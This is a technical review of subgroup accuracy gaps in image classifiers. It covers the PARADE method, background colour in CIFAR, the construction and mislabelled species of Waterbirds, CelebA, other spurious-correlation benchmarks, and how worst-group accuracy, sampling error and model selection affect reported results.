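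If each species has one colour, comparing accuracy across colours means comparing different sets of species. A classifier may do badly on olive birds because the one olive species resembles several others. To isolate the effect of colour, researchers would need images of the same species in common and rare colours, like the yellow and blue finches in the invented example. Waterbirds does not provide such images either, because it varies the background and not the plumage.

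### PARADE

Dullerud and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps with a method called PARADE (partial attribute de-correlation). It gives the network two embeddings that share a feature extractor. One learns to group birds by species and the other by colour. During training, the method penalises overlap between them, and afterwards the developer discards the colour embedding.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{species}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{colour}} - \rho\, c$$

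where $c$ measures how closely the two embeddings are related, and $\alpha$ and $\rho$ set the strength of the added terms. A small extra network learns to make $c$ as large as possible by finding whatever connection remains. The method reverses the resulting training signal before it reaches the embeddings, so they change in the direction that weakens the connection. The separation is only partial, since the shared extractor still has to supply information about colour.

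On the birds, the effects were small and mixed:

| Gap between colours, in points | Margin loss | Margin loss with PARADE | Triplet loss | Triplet loss with PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 17.6 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| NMI | 32.6 | 34.9 | 35.9 | 37.2 |
| Downstream accuracy | 15.3 | 16.3 | 15.4 | 14.8 |
| Downstream recall | 36.3 | 35.2 | 33.7 | 27.6 |

PARADE widened the uniformity gap with both losses and the accuracy gap with margin loss. Its largest improvement, 6.1 points in macro-averaged recall, is well within the variation between training runs, which was about 12 points for the triplet loss alone. Accuracy on olive birds, the worst group, fell from 66% to 60%, though this could also be due to chance.

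Sampling rare colours more often when training the downstream classifier did about as well, with an accuracy gap of 14.3 points and an overall accuracy of 80.2%. Fitting a separate classifier for each group had nearly closed the gap between species, but on colours it lowered overall accuracy to 49.0% and widened the gap to 42.6 points, probably because the rarest colours had fewer than 30 training photographs each.

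PARADE did the most harm on CelebA, where the task was to identify people and the attribute was estimated skin tone. The accuracy gap between lighter and darker skin tones grew from 8.2 to 13.1 points, and overall accuracy fell from 83.1% to 69.2%. Dullerud and colleagues suggest that the darkest category, which made up less than 1% of the data, was too small for the network to learn other ways of telling those faces apart.

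### Background colours in CIFAR

In *Better May Not Be Fairer*, Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022) studied a colour attribute that does vary within each class. They labelled the background colours of all 20,000 test images in CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 10 classes instead of 100. The resulting datasets, CIFAR10-B and CIFAR100-B, have seven colour labels and one label for everything else.

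One person labelled the backgrounds, choosing the colour that covered most of the area around the object. If two colours covered about the same area, the labeller chose the more distant one, so a can in front of a blue sky had a blue background. Two other people checked 500 images and agreed with 91.8% of the labels, and discussion settled another 5.4%. Nobody labelled the training images, so the datasets cannot be used to check directly whether a background colour was rare in training.

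A ResNet-18 reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy within a class varied with the background. Accuracy was especially low for some groups of aeroplanes, birds and deer. These gaps remained after ImageNet pretraining and after standard data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

To summarise the variation, Chiu and colleagues introduced a measure called MacroStd. For each class, they calculate the standard deviation of accuracy across backgrounds, counting each background by its number of images. They then combine the $C$ classes:

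$$\text{MacroStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \sigma_i^2}$$

The ResNet-18 scored 2.24 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.24 on CIFAR-100. They interpret the variation as evidence that the network relies on background colour.

Some of this variation must be chance, because many groups are tiny. CIFAR-10 has 609 test aeroplanes on blue backgrounds but only seven on black and four on red, where one mistake lowers accuracy to 75%. If a classifier were equally accurate on every background, the expected variance within a class would still be about

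$$\sigma^2_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{(G-1)\,p\,(1-p)}{N-1}$$

for $G$ backgrounds, $N$ test images and an accuracy of $p$. With 1,000 images per class and 95% accuracy, chance alone produces a MacroStd of about 1.8 points on CIFAR-10. With 100 images per class and 79% accuracy, it produces about 10 points on CIFAR-100. The measured values are higher, so there is probably a real effect, but it is much smaller than they suggest. Subtracting the chance variance leaves roughly 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100.

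The proposed remedy, FlowAug, uses a generative model to change the overall style of an image, including its colours, while keeping the object. On CIFAR-10, the version with the lowest MacroStd scored 1.65 and raised accuracy to 96.2%. Chance alone would give a MacroStd of about 1.6 at that accuracy, so the remaining effect of the background may be very small. But part of the improvement comes from the higher accuracy itself, since chance variation shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. On CIFAR-100, the best version reduced MacroStd to 11.23, while two common augmentation methods, Cutout and CutMix, raised it slightly.

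Even a real difference in accuracy between backgrounds does not prove that the network uses the background. A photograph of an aeroplane against black may have been taken at night, when the aeroplane itself is hard to see. To show that the background colour causes the difference, an experiment would have to change the background and leave the object unchanged.

### Rare combinations of attributes

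The bird and CIFAR studies each consider one attribute at a time. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) considers 20 at once, including colour, texture, material and shape. Together these attributes have more than 300 possible values.

CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared embedding space, was used to assign the values automatically. The reference for each value was the image in a large version of ImageNet that best matched a sentence such as "The photo is Brown". Each new photograph then received the value of the reference image it most resembled. This method needs no human labelling, but a photograph might match a reference because it shows a similar object rather than because it has the same colour.

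Ma and colleagues then ranked the values of each attribute from most to least common within a class. An image's scarcity score is the sum of its 20 ranks:

$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{20} \text{rank}_j$$

An image with the most common value of every attribute scores 20. The average score on ImageNet is 124.6, an average rank of about six per attribute. The score does not reflect how much rarer one value is than the next, and attributes with many possible values can add more to it than attributes with few.

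Across 12 datasets, accuracy was generally higher and more stable for images with common values of a single attribute. But images with rare values were not consistently harder to classify, which fits the results for bird colour. Ma and colleagues suggest that a rare colour may have little effect on accuracy when the shape and texture are ordinary. When they used the combined score instead of a single attribute, accuracy fell as scarcity increased.

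They divided each test set into the 30% of images with the lowest scarcity scores, the next 30%, and the 40% with the highest. The table shows some of the results for networks trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. ResNeXt-50 is a 50-layer variant of ResNet.

| Dataset and network | Common | Middle | Rare | Reported overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 54.6% |
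| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 68.2% | 47.3% | 21.7% | 48.4% |
| CUB-200, ResNet-18 | 90.9% | 91.7% | 86.4% | 92.4% |
| CUB-200, ResNeXt-50 | 98.4% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 94.3% |

Some of these figures cannot be right. The ResNet-18's overall accuracy on CUB-200 is given as 92.4%, but its accuracy is lower than that in all three subsets, and overall accuracy is an average of the three. Accuracy generally declines as attributes become scarcer across many datasets, but the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable.

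Ma and colleagues also tested a remedy that selects each training image with a probability proportional to $r^{1.2}$. On ImageNet, an image one standard deviation above the average scarcity appears about twice as often as one that far below it. Adding this sampling to CutMix raised a ResNeXt-50's accuracy by 3.5 points on rare images and 1.0 point on common ones. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 types of car, a ResNet-18 improved by 6.7 points on rare images and 5.4 on common ones. The larger gains on rare images suggest that scarcity contributes to the errors, but common images in Stanford Cars improved nearly as much, so the method must also help in some other way.

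## The benchmark datasets

The experiments on CUB-200 and CIFAR used unaltered photographs, so an unusual colour often came with an unusual species or scene. Most research on subgroup gaps instead uses a few datasets, most commonly Waterbirds and CelebA, that were chosen for or built around one known attribute.

### The construction of Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds from CUB-200, which provides each bird's outline and species. They divided the 200 species into two classes. The waterbird class contains the seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and the waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). All other species, including the kingfishers, are landbirds.

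They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. Water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its usual background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between water and land backgrounds.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
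|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of the training images and 50% of the test images.

The even split makes accuracy on the rare groups easier to measure. A test set with the training proportions would contain about 68 waterbirds on land. If a classifier got 60% of them right, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for the 642 images in the even split.

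The even split of the validation set is harder to justify. Sagawa and colleagues point out that developers usually split validation images off from their training data, so both sets have the same skew. A validation set of this size split this way would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and one mistake would change the group's accuracy by 7 points. The actual validation set has about 130, more than twice as many as the training set. Researchers who use it to choose a method's settings therefore have information about the rare group that few developers would have.

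### Landbirds in the waterbird class

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported two labelling faults in Waterbirds. Some of the Places photographs already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. Also, some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds because of similarities between species names. The researchers removed the images with extra birds and corrected the labels.

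The second fault probably comes from a text search for "tern", which would also match "Eastern" and "Western". *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) sorts the same 200 species into landbirds and waterbirds, and it lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds, although all three live on land.

Waterbirds very likely contains the same three errors. The 2026 list has 46 waterbird species, or 23% of the total, and waterbirds make up 23.2% of the Waterbirds training images. Removing the three landbirds from the list would lower the expected share to 21.5%.

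Three of the 200 species, all towhees or meadowlarks, are landbirds labeled as waterbirds, and they make up about 7% of the waterbird class. About four of the 56 training images of "waterbirds on land" probably show landbirds. An expert who identified every test bird correctly would score only about 93% on waterbirds. To score higher, a network would have to learn to classify towhees and meadowlarks as waterbirds.

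After making both corrections, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% with standard training, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. The corrections probably explain little of this increase. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reported 80.1% with standard training on a version that still had all 4,795 training images. Differences in how the teams trained and selected their networks are a more likely cause.

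CUB-200 also has errors in its species labels. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained visual classification (telling similar categories apart), used corrected labels from the team behind another bird dataset and dropped 119 images because they showed species outside the 200. Such errors matter more for experiments on species than for Waterbirds, since people usually confuse a bird with another of the same broad type (waterbird or landbird).

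### What pasted backgrounds can show

Pasting birds onto backgrounds solves a problem with the experiments on background colour in CIFAR, where other differences between the images could also explain a gap in accuracy. In the Waterbirds test set, the background does not depend on the bird, so waterbirds on land should have much the same mix of species, poses and image quality as waterbirds on water. If a classifier is much less accurate on one of these groups, the background is almost certainly the reason.

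Pasting birds onto new backgrounds makes the images less realistic. Some show gulls in bamboo forests, where gulls do not live, and a pasted bird may have sharp edges or the wrong lighting. A network trained on such images may treat backgrounds differently from one trained on ordinary photographs.

The ImageNet backgrounds challenge gives some idea of how much pasting matters. It uses nine broad ImageNet classes and tests networks on several altered versions of the same photographs. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list these results for a ResNet-50:

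| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Object pasted onto a background from the same class | 89.8% |
| Object pasted onto a random background | 75.6% |
| Object with the background removed | 85.6% |

Pasting an object onto a familiar type of background lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, and using a random background instead lowered it by another 14.2 points. The network therefore relied on the background, but comparing only the original photographs with the random-background images would have exaggerated the effect by almost half. Waterbirds avoids this error because all its training and test images are composites, but it still cannot show how large the gap would be in natural photographs.

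*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, published in October 2026, studies models that answer questions about images. It still uses the Waterbirds task but returns to the unaltered CUB photographs. The researchers correct a model's answer about one bird, then check whether the correction carries over to other photographs of that species, with and without water in view. They used another model to label which backgrounds contained water.

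The mislabelled species are a bigger problem here than in Waterbirds. The researchers kept only photographs that the models they studied had misclassified, and a model that correctly called a meadowlark a landbird would have counted as wrong. The three species account for about 180 of CUB's 11,788 photographs, or 1.5%, but could make up as much as 16% of the 1,136 selected examples. Correcting a model on those photographs would teach it the wrong label.

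### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, split into 162,770 for training, 19,867 for validation and 19,962 for testing. Each has yes-or-no labels for attributes such as glasses, smiling and blond hair. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, with male or female as the attribute.

*Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that non-blond women make up 44% of the data, non-blond men 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1%. The training set contains 1,387 blond men and the test set contains 180.

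CelebA and Waterbirds are often used together, but the correlated attribute is more useful for guessing the class in Waterbirds. There, a guess based on the background alone is right 95% of the time. In CelebA, only about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess is "not blond" whether or not the gender is known, and it is right 85% of the time. Gender helps only when the hair is hard to judge, for example in poor lighting. The gap in CelebA therefore owes more to the scarcity of blond people in general than to the correlation between gender and hair color.

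Blond men make up about 0.9% of the images in both the training and test sets of CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues could not balance this test set as they had balanced Waterbirds, because they could not create more photographs of blond men. With standard training, they measured 41.1% accuracy on this group, but the test set has only 180 such images, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Small differences between methods on CelebA may therefore be due to chance.

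The gender labels record an annotator's judgment of a face, with only two options, and not how the person identifies. Even a low error rate could matter, because blond women far outnumber blond men. If annotators had marked 1% of the blond women as male, about 230 women would be among the 1,387 "blond men". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, which includes CelebA, does not consider the effect of wrong labels.

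Training methods that use group labels may work even if those labels are not very accurate. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average. They replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling and glasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used gender and 37.8% for standard training with otherwise similar settings. They still needed the gender labels to measure these accuracies.

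Because the photographs are natural, blond men may also differ from blond women in hair length, make-up, age or lighting. Low accuracy on blond men therefore does not show that the classifier makes these errors because it recognises them as men.

### Other image benchmarks

The table compares nine other datasets. The figures for MetaShift, NICO++, the ImageNet backgrounds set and Living17 describe the versions Yang and colleagues used. The smallest-group figures for UrbanCars and the two SpuCo datasets are derived from the proportions Joshi and colleagues report.

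| Dataset | Class | Attribute | Smallest training group | Images | Main unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Handwritten digit, 0–4 or 5–9 | Colour of the digit | About 7.5% of images | Recoloured | Spurious correlation |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 196 of 2,276 | Natural | Spurious correlation |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object and animal | Six settings, such as grass, water or dim light | 0 | Natural | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance, missing values |
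| ImageNet backgrounds | Nine broad categories | Background | Not labelled | Natural in training, pasted in testing | Missing values |
| Living17 | 17 kinds of animal | Subtype of the animal | 0 | Natural | Missing values |
| Spawrious | Four dog breeds | Background | 0 | Generated by an image model | Spurious correlation, missing combinations |
| UrbanCars | City car or country car | Background and a nearby object | About 10 of 7,989 | Pasted | Two spurious correlations |
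| SpuCoAnimals | Landbird, waterbird, small dog or big dog | Background | About 500 of 42,000 | Natural | Spurious correlation |
| SpuCoSun | Four kinds of place | Object in the scene | About 35 of 28,092 | Natural scenes with generated objects | Spurious correlation |

**Coloured MNIST** gives researchers complete control over the correlation between colour and class label. In its best-known version, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so that colour predicts the label better than shape does. In one of many variants, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues put a small blue square in the corner of 99% of the digits from 0 to 4 and 1% of the others, then tested the network with squares only on the digits from 5 to 9. Such experiments can show that a method works in principle, but they offer little guidance on photographs, where both the attribute and the class vary much more.

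**MetaShift** has the advantage of using natural photographs, in which cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. Because this correlation is mild and the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training set, MetaShift is a poor test of what happens when a group is almost absent from the training data.

**NICO++** is the broadest of these datasets, with 60 classes in six settings. To create missing combinations, Yang and colleagues removed from the training set every pair of class and setting that had fewer than 75 images. They kept up to 50 test images for each pair, for a total of 17,483, enough for about 350 groups. With so many small groups, the worst-group accuracy is hard to interpret. If a classifier were 85% accurate on every group, the lowest measured score among 350 groups of 50 images would still be about 70% by chance.

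**The ImageNet backgrounds set and Living17** have no attribute labels, so researchers can compare accuracy between classes but not between attribute values. In Living17, each class covers several subtypes of animal, and the test images show only subtypes that were absent from training. Yang and colleagues concede that the attribute is hard to identify here. A low score may simply mean that the test animals look very different from those in training.

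**Spawrious** contains images of dogs in chosen surroundings that a text-to-image model generated. Its test images show each breed against backgrounds it did not have in training. The images don't have the cut-out edges found in Waterbirds, and researchers can generate as many as they need. But the model may draw a breed slightly differently in each setting, so the background may not be the only thing that changes.

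### More classes and more groups

Most of these benchmarks have one attribute, and in Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift it has only two values. Real photographs have many attributes. Yang and colleagues note earlier evidence that making a network rely less on one spurious attribute can make it rely more on another, which a benchmark with a single attribute can't detect.

UrbanCars has two attributes, the background and a nearby object, and each class of car has a usual value for both. In training, 90.25% of the cars in each class have both usual values, 4.75% have only the usual background, 4.75% have only the usual object, and 0.25% have neither, which is about ten of the about 4,000 cars per class. These proportions are expected if each attribute independently takes its usual value 95% of the time.

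Joshi and colleagues created SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun to test networks on more classes and groups. For SpuCoAnimals, they selected ImageNet photographs of birds on land or water and dogs indoors or outdoors, choosing 20 images with the usual background for every image with the less common one.

SpuCoSun reverses the usual arrangement, since the class is the scene and the attribute is an object. The scenes are recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure sites. An image model added the objects, which usually match the scene: sports equipment, fruit and vegetables, baked goods or containers, respectively. Each class has its usual kind of object in 98.5% of its training images and each of the other three in 0.5%. (The paper gives 28,092 once as the number of training images per class and once as the total. The table above assumes it is the total.)

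They then compared standard training with eight methods meant to improve worst-group accuracy. Some use group labels, while others infer the groups from an initial network's behaviour. For each method, they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which helps explain why standard training does so much better on CelebA here than in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. The last column is the difference between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over the eight methods.

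| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Best method: worst group | Mean gap, eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 97.8% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 6.9 points |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 83.4% | 78.7% | 91.0% | 3.4 points |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 96.4% | 56.8% | 84.3% | 12.7 points |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 75.8% | 39.0% | 70.1% | 13.0 points |
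| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 96.0% | 29.3% | 69.9% | 15.1 points |

Good results on Waterbirds and CelebA clearly do not carry over to the harder datasets. Joshi and colleagues go further and describe the gap as growing almost linearly with the number of groups, from at most 5 points with four groups to nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. Their individual results fit this less well. The mean gap rises sharply between four and eight groups but only slightly between eight and sixteen. For group balancing, which samples every group equally often, it is 10.1 points on UrbanCars and 9.2 on both SpuCo datasets. (Group balancing also has exactly the same average and worst-group accuracy on the two SpuCo datasets, which may be a copying error.)

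These datasets differ in the size of their smallest group as well as in the number of groups. The smallest group has 56 training images in Waterbirds, 35 in SpuCoSun and only about 10 in UrbanCars. The networks for the SpuCo datasets started from CLIP, while the others had been pretrained on ImageNet. Joshi and colleagues accept that a controlled comparison is impossible, because changing the number of groups or classes also changes other properties of the data.

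Chance also widens the measured gap more when there are more groups. SpuCoSun has 12 minority groups with about 250 test images each. If a classifier were 70% accurate on all of them, the lowest of the 12 measured scores would average about 5 points lower. In Waterbirds, which has two minority groups with at least 642 test images each, the same effect is about one point at most.

Joshi and colleagues suggest two reasons why having more groups might really make a dataset harder. Developers have to find training settings that suit many weak groups at once, and group DRO can concentrate on a few of them. On SpuCoSun, group DRO gave very different weights to equally large minority groups of the same class.

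They also conclude that improving worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy more when there are more classes. The evidence for this is mixed. Group balancing lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 79.1% on SpuCoSun, but raised it from 75.8% to 79.1% on SpuCoAnimals, which also has four classes. Among the eight methods, the trade-off on both datasets depends on a single method with high average and low worst-group accuracy. Across the other seven, methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have slightly higher average accuracy too.

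In the paper's most controlled comparison, Joshi and colleagues made a second version of SpuCoSun in which each kind of object takes only one form. Sports equipment, for example, is always a golf ball, whereas in the original version it can also be a basketball or a tennis ball. The images are otherwise identical, and the groups are the same size. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was 21.9% with uniform objects and 29.3% with varied ones. The size of the gap therefore depends on how easy the attribute is to learn, as well as on how many images each group has.

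## Overall accuracy, per-group accuracy and what each hides

For standard training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.3%, and Yang and colleagues report 84.1%. Yet Yang and colleagues' networks did better on their worst group, scoring 69.1% compared with 60.0%. Most of the 13-point difference between the averages is probably due to the two teams weighting the groups differently when averaging.

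### Weighting the groups

Let $\text{acc}_g$ be a classifier's test accuracy on group $g$, and let $G$ be the number of groups. Papers combine the group accuracies in four main ways:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g^{\text{test}}}{n^{\text{test}}}\,\text{acc}_g$$

$$\text{training-weighted accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g^{\text{train}}}{n^{\text{train}}}\,\text{acc}_g$$

$$\text{group-balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \text{acc}_g$$

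$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g\, \text{acc}_g$$

$n_g^{\text{train}}$ and $n_g^{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of training and test images in group $g$. All four use accuracies measured on test images and differ only in their weights.

The subgroup gap usually means either an average minus the worst-group accuracy, or the best group's accuracy minus the worst group's.

Suppose a classifier has these invented accuracies on Waterbirds:

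| Group | Accuracy | Share of training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99% | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Landbird on water | 75% | 3.8% | 38.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 60% | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 22.0% | 11.1% |

The classifier's worst-group accuracy is 60%, and the size of the subgroup gap depends on what that is compared with. Worst-group accuracy is 36.7 points below training-weighted accuracy (96.7%), 24.9 points below overall accuracy (84.9%), 22.3 points below group-balanced accuracy (82.3%) and 39 points below accuracy on the best group.

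Suppose a classifier gets every waterbird on land wrong. This lowers training-weighted accuracy by at most 1.2 points, but it lowers overall accuracy on the unmodified test set by 11.1 points and group-balanced accuracy by 25 points. Worst-group accuracy falls to zero.

Each average estimates how often the classifier would be right on a different mix of new photographs. Training-weighted accuracy applies to the same mix as the training set. Overall accuracy on the Waterbirds test set is for a mix in which each kind of bird is on land half the time, and group-balanced accuracy is for one in which waterbirds are also as common as landbirds. If the paper lists the accuracy of every group, a developer who knows where people will use the classifier can instead weight the groups by the proportions expected there.

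### The standard-training scores

The appendix to the paper by Sagawa and colleagues explains that their Waterbirds average uses the groups' shares of the training set as weights. Their 97.3% is therefore a training-weighted accuracy. They trained for 300 passes through the Waterbirds images and 50 through the CelebA images, with these results:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, training images | 100.0% | 100.0% |
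| Worst-group accuracy, training images | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Average accuracy, test images | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy, test images | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Gap between average and worst group, test images | 37.3 points | 53.7 points |

If the worst group on Waterbirds was waterbirds on land, the network's mistakes on that group account for only 0.5 of the 2.7 points of average error. With the test set's actual group proportions, the same mistakes would lower overall accuracy by 4.4 points, to at most 95.6%.

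Yang and colleagues define average accuracy as the accuracy over all test images, with no reweighting. They also report group-balanced accuracy, which they call adjusted accuracy, and class-balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. For standard training, they measured the following:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 84.1% | 95.1% |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 83.1% | 93.4% |
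| Group-balanced accuracy | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 69.1% | 62.6% |

The two balanced figures must be identical on Waterbirds, because its test set splits each class evenly between the backgrounds. On CelebA they differ by 6.5 points. Blond men are such a small part of the blond class that a classifier can do well on the class while often misclassifying them, so balancing the classes does little to reveal those errors.

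### Sampling error

A group's accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of photographs. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ photographs from the group, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 3.7 points for 180 blond men and an accuracy near 50%. The 7-point margin of error given earlier for this group is about twice that. Sagawa and colleagues report the same standard error for a CelebA score of 47.8%. They report 1.9 points for a score of 63.7% on Waterbirds, where the smallest test groups have 642 images.

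Two classifiers tested on the same photographs share some of this error, since both tend to get the hard photographs wrong. The uncertainty in the gap between their accuracies therefore depends on how often they disagree. Suppose that, among the 180 blond men, only the first classifier is right on 20 and only the second is right on 10. The first then leads by 5.6 points with a standard error of 3.0, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that it is better.

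Accuracy also varies between training runs, because networks trained with different random starting values or image orders make different mistakes. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of standard training had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs by Yang and colleagues, and 1.0 point over five runs by Idrissi and colleagues. These figures exclude sampling error because every run used the same test photographs.

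*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) fitted new last layers to the features of existing networks. Its fitting procedure for standard training always reaches the same solution, so the standard deviation between runs was zero. That figure doesn't include the sampling error in the worst-group accuracy, which was estimated from a finite number of bird images.

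### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. Suppose a classifier is exactly 80% accurate on each of four groups, and the test set has 180 photographs of each. The standard error for each group is 3.0 percentage points, so the four measured accuracies might be 82%, 79%, 84% and 77%. The reported worst-group accuracy would be 77%, even though the classifier is equally accurate on all four groups.

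For $k$ groups with the same true accuracy $\mu$ and standard error $\sigma$, the expected minimum is roughly

$$E\big[\min_g \text{acc}_g\big] \approx \mu - c_k\,\sigma$$

Octadion and colleagues give $c_k$ as 0.56 for two groups, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.16 for five. In the example, the worst-group accuracy would average about 76.9%. The formula treats the errors as independent and bell-shaped, which is only approximately true.

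The bias almost disappears when one group's accuracy is far below the rest, as it was for blond men in the CelebA network that scored 41.1%, because that group will have the lowest score whichever test images are sampled. When a method makes the groups about equally accurate, its worst-group accuracy becomes an underestimate, so comparisons with standard training slightly understate how much the method improved the worst group.

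On CelebA the effect is small because only the score for blond men is very noisy. If accuracy were 90% in every group, the effect would lower the reported figure by about 0.9 points, compared with about 15 points in the earlier NICO++ example.

A researcher can avoid the bias by identifying the worst group on the validation set and then reporting that group's accuracy on the test set, so noise in the test set doesn't affect the choice of group.

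### Choosing which model to test

Standard training is a family of procedures, and someone has to choose the size of the training steps, when to stop, and how strongly to penalise large parameters. Such a penalty adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and a larger $\lambda$ keeps them smaller. Sagawa and colleagues alone report four versions of standard training:

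| Version | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the training images | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Usual penalty, full training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Penalty and stopping point chosen by worst-group validation accuracy | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |

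On Waterbirds, average accuracy varies by 3.5 points across versions, while worst-group accuracy varies by 57. On CelebA, the version with the highest average accuracy is 10 points below the best version on the worst group, blond men. A developer who chose it for its extra 0.9 points of average accuracy would be choosing poorly for that group and couldn't tell from the average.

Other teams have obtained much higher scores from standard training. Yang and colleagues searched 16 random combinations of settings to get the 69.1% they report on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations, trained for 360 passes, and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group validation accuracy. They reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA.

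The measure used to select the model probably does not explain most of the difference between 69.1% and 85.5%. Yang and colleagues got the same 69.1% when they chose the model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, which should give the highest score available. (In a separate comparison of network types, one of their ResNet-50s reached 76.5%.) The range of training settings searched is a likelier reason. Yang and colleagues used batches of 64 to 128 images, while Idrissi and colleagues tried batches as small as two and also varied the penalty on large parameters. Nobody has changed these settings one at a time to find out which matters.

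These differences are as large as the improvements claimed in many papers. A new method that scored 85% on Waterbirds would beat the 60.0% baseline by 25 points but fall half a point short of the 85.5% baseline. The comparison provides little evidence about the method unless standard training was tuned as thoroughly.

#### What a poor selection measure costs

Yang and colleagues tested selection measures with standard training and many other methods. For each training run, they picked the point where a given validation measure was best and compared the worst-group test accuracy there with the highest it reached during the run.

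Stopping training at the best overall accuracy led to an average loss of 15.0 points across six datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Stopping at the best worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model handles worst, led to a loss of only 1.8 points. Across all twelve datasets, the losses were 10.2 and 2.4 points. Calibration error (explained below) was the worst of the 14 measures tested, with a loss of 17.9 points.

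Worst-class accuracy is attractive because it needs no attribute labels, but most of its advantage seems to come from datasets with very uneven classes. The table lists the losses alongside normalised entropy, which is 1 when all classes are equally common.

| Dataset | Normalised entropy of the classes | Loss when choosing by overall accuracy | Loss when choosing by worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
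| MIMICNotes (hospital notes) | 0.45 | 19.9 points | 0.1 points |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.47 | 30.9 points | 0.4 points |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 18.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 7.2 points | 0.8 points |
| NICO++ | 0.98 | 7.1 points | 5.3 points |
| MetaShift | 0.99 | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

The pattern has at least one exception. CXRMultisite, another X-ray dataset, has the most uneven classes of all, yet choosing by worst-class accuracy still led to a 6.9-point loss.

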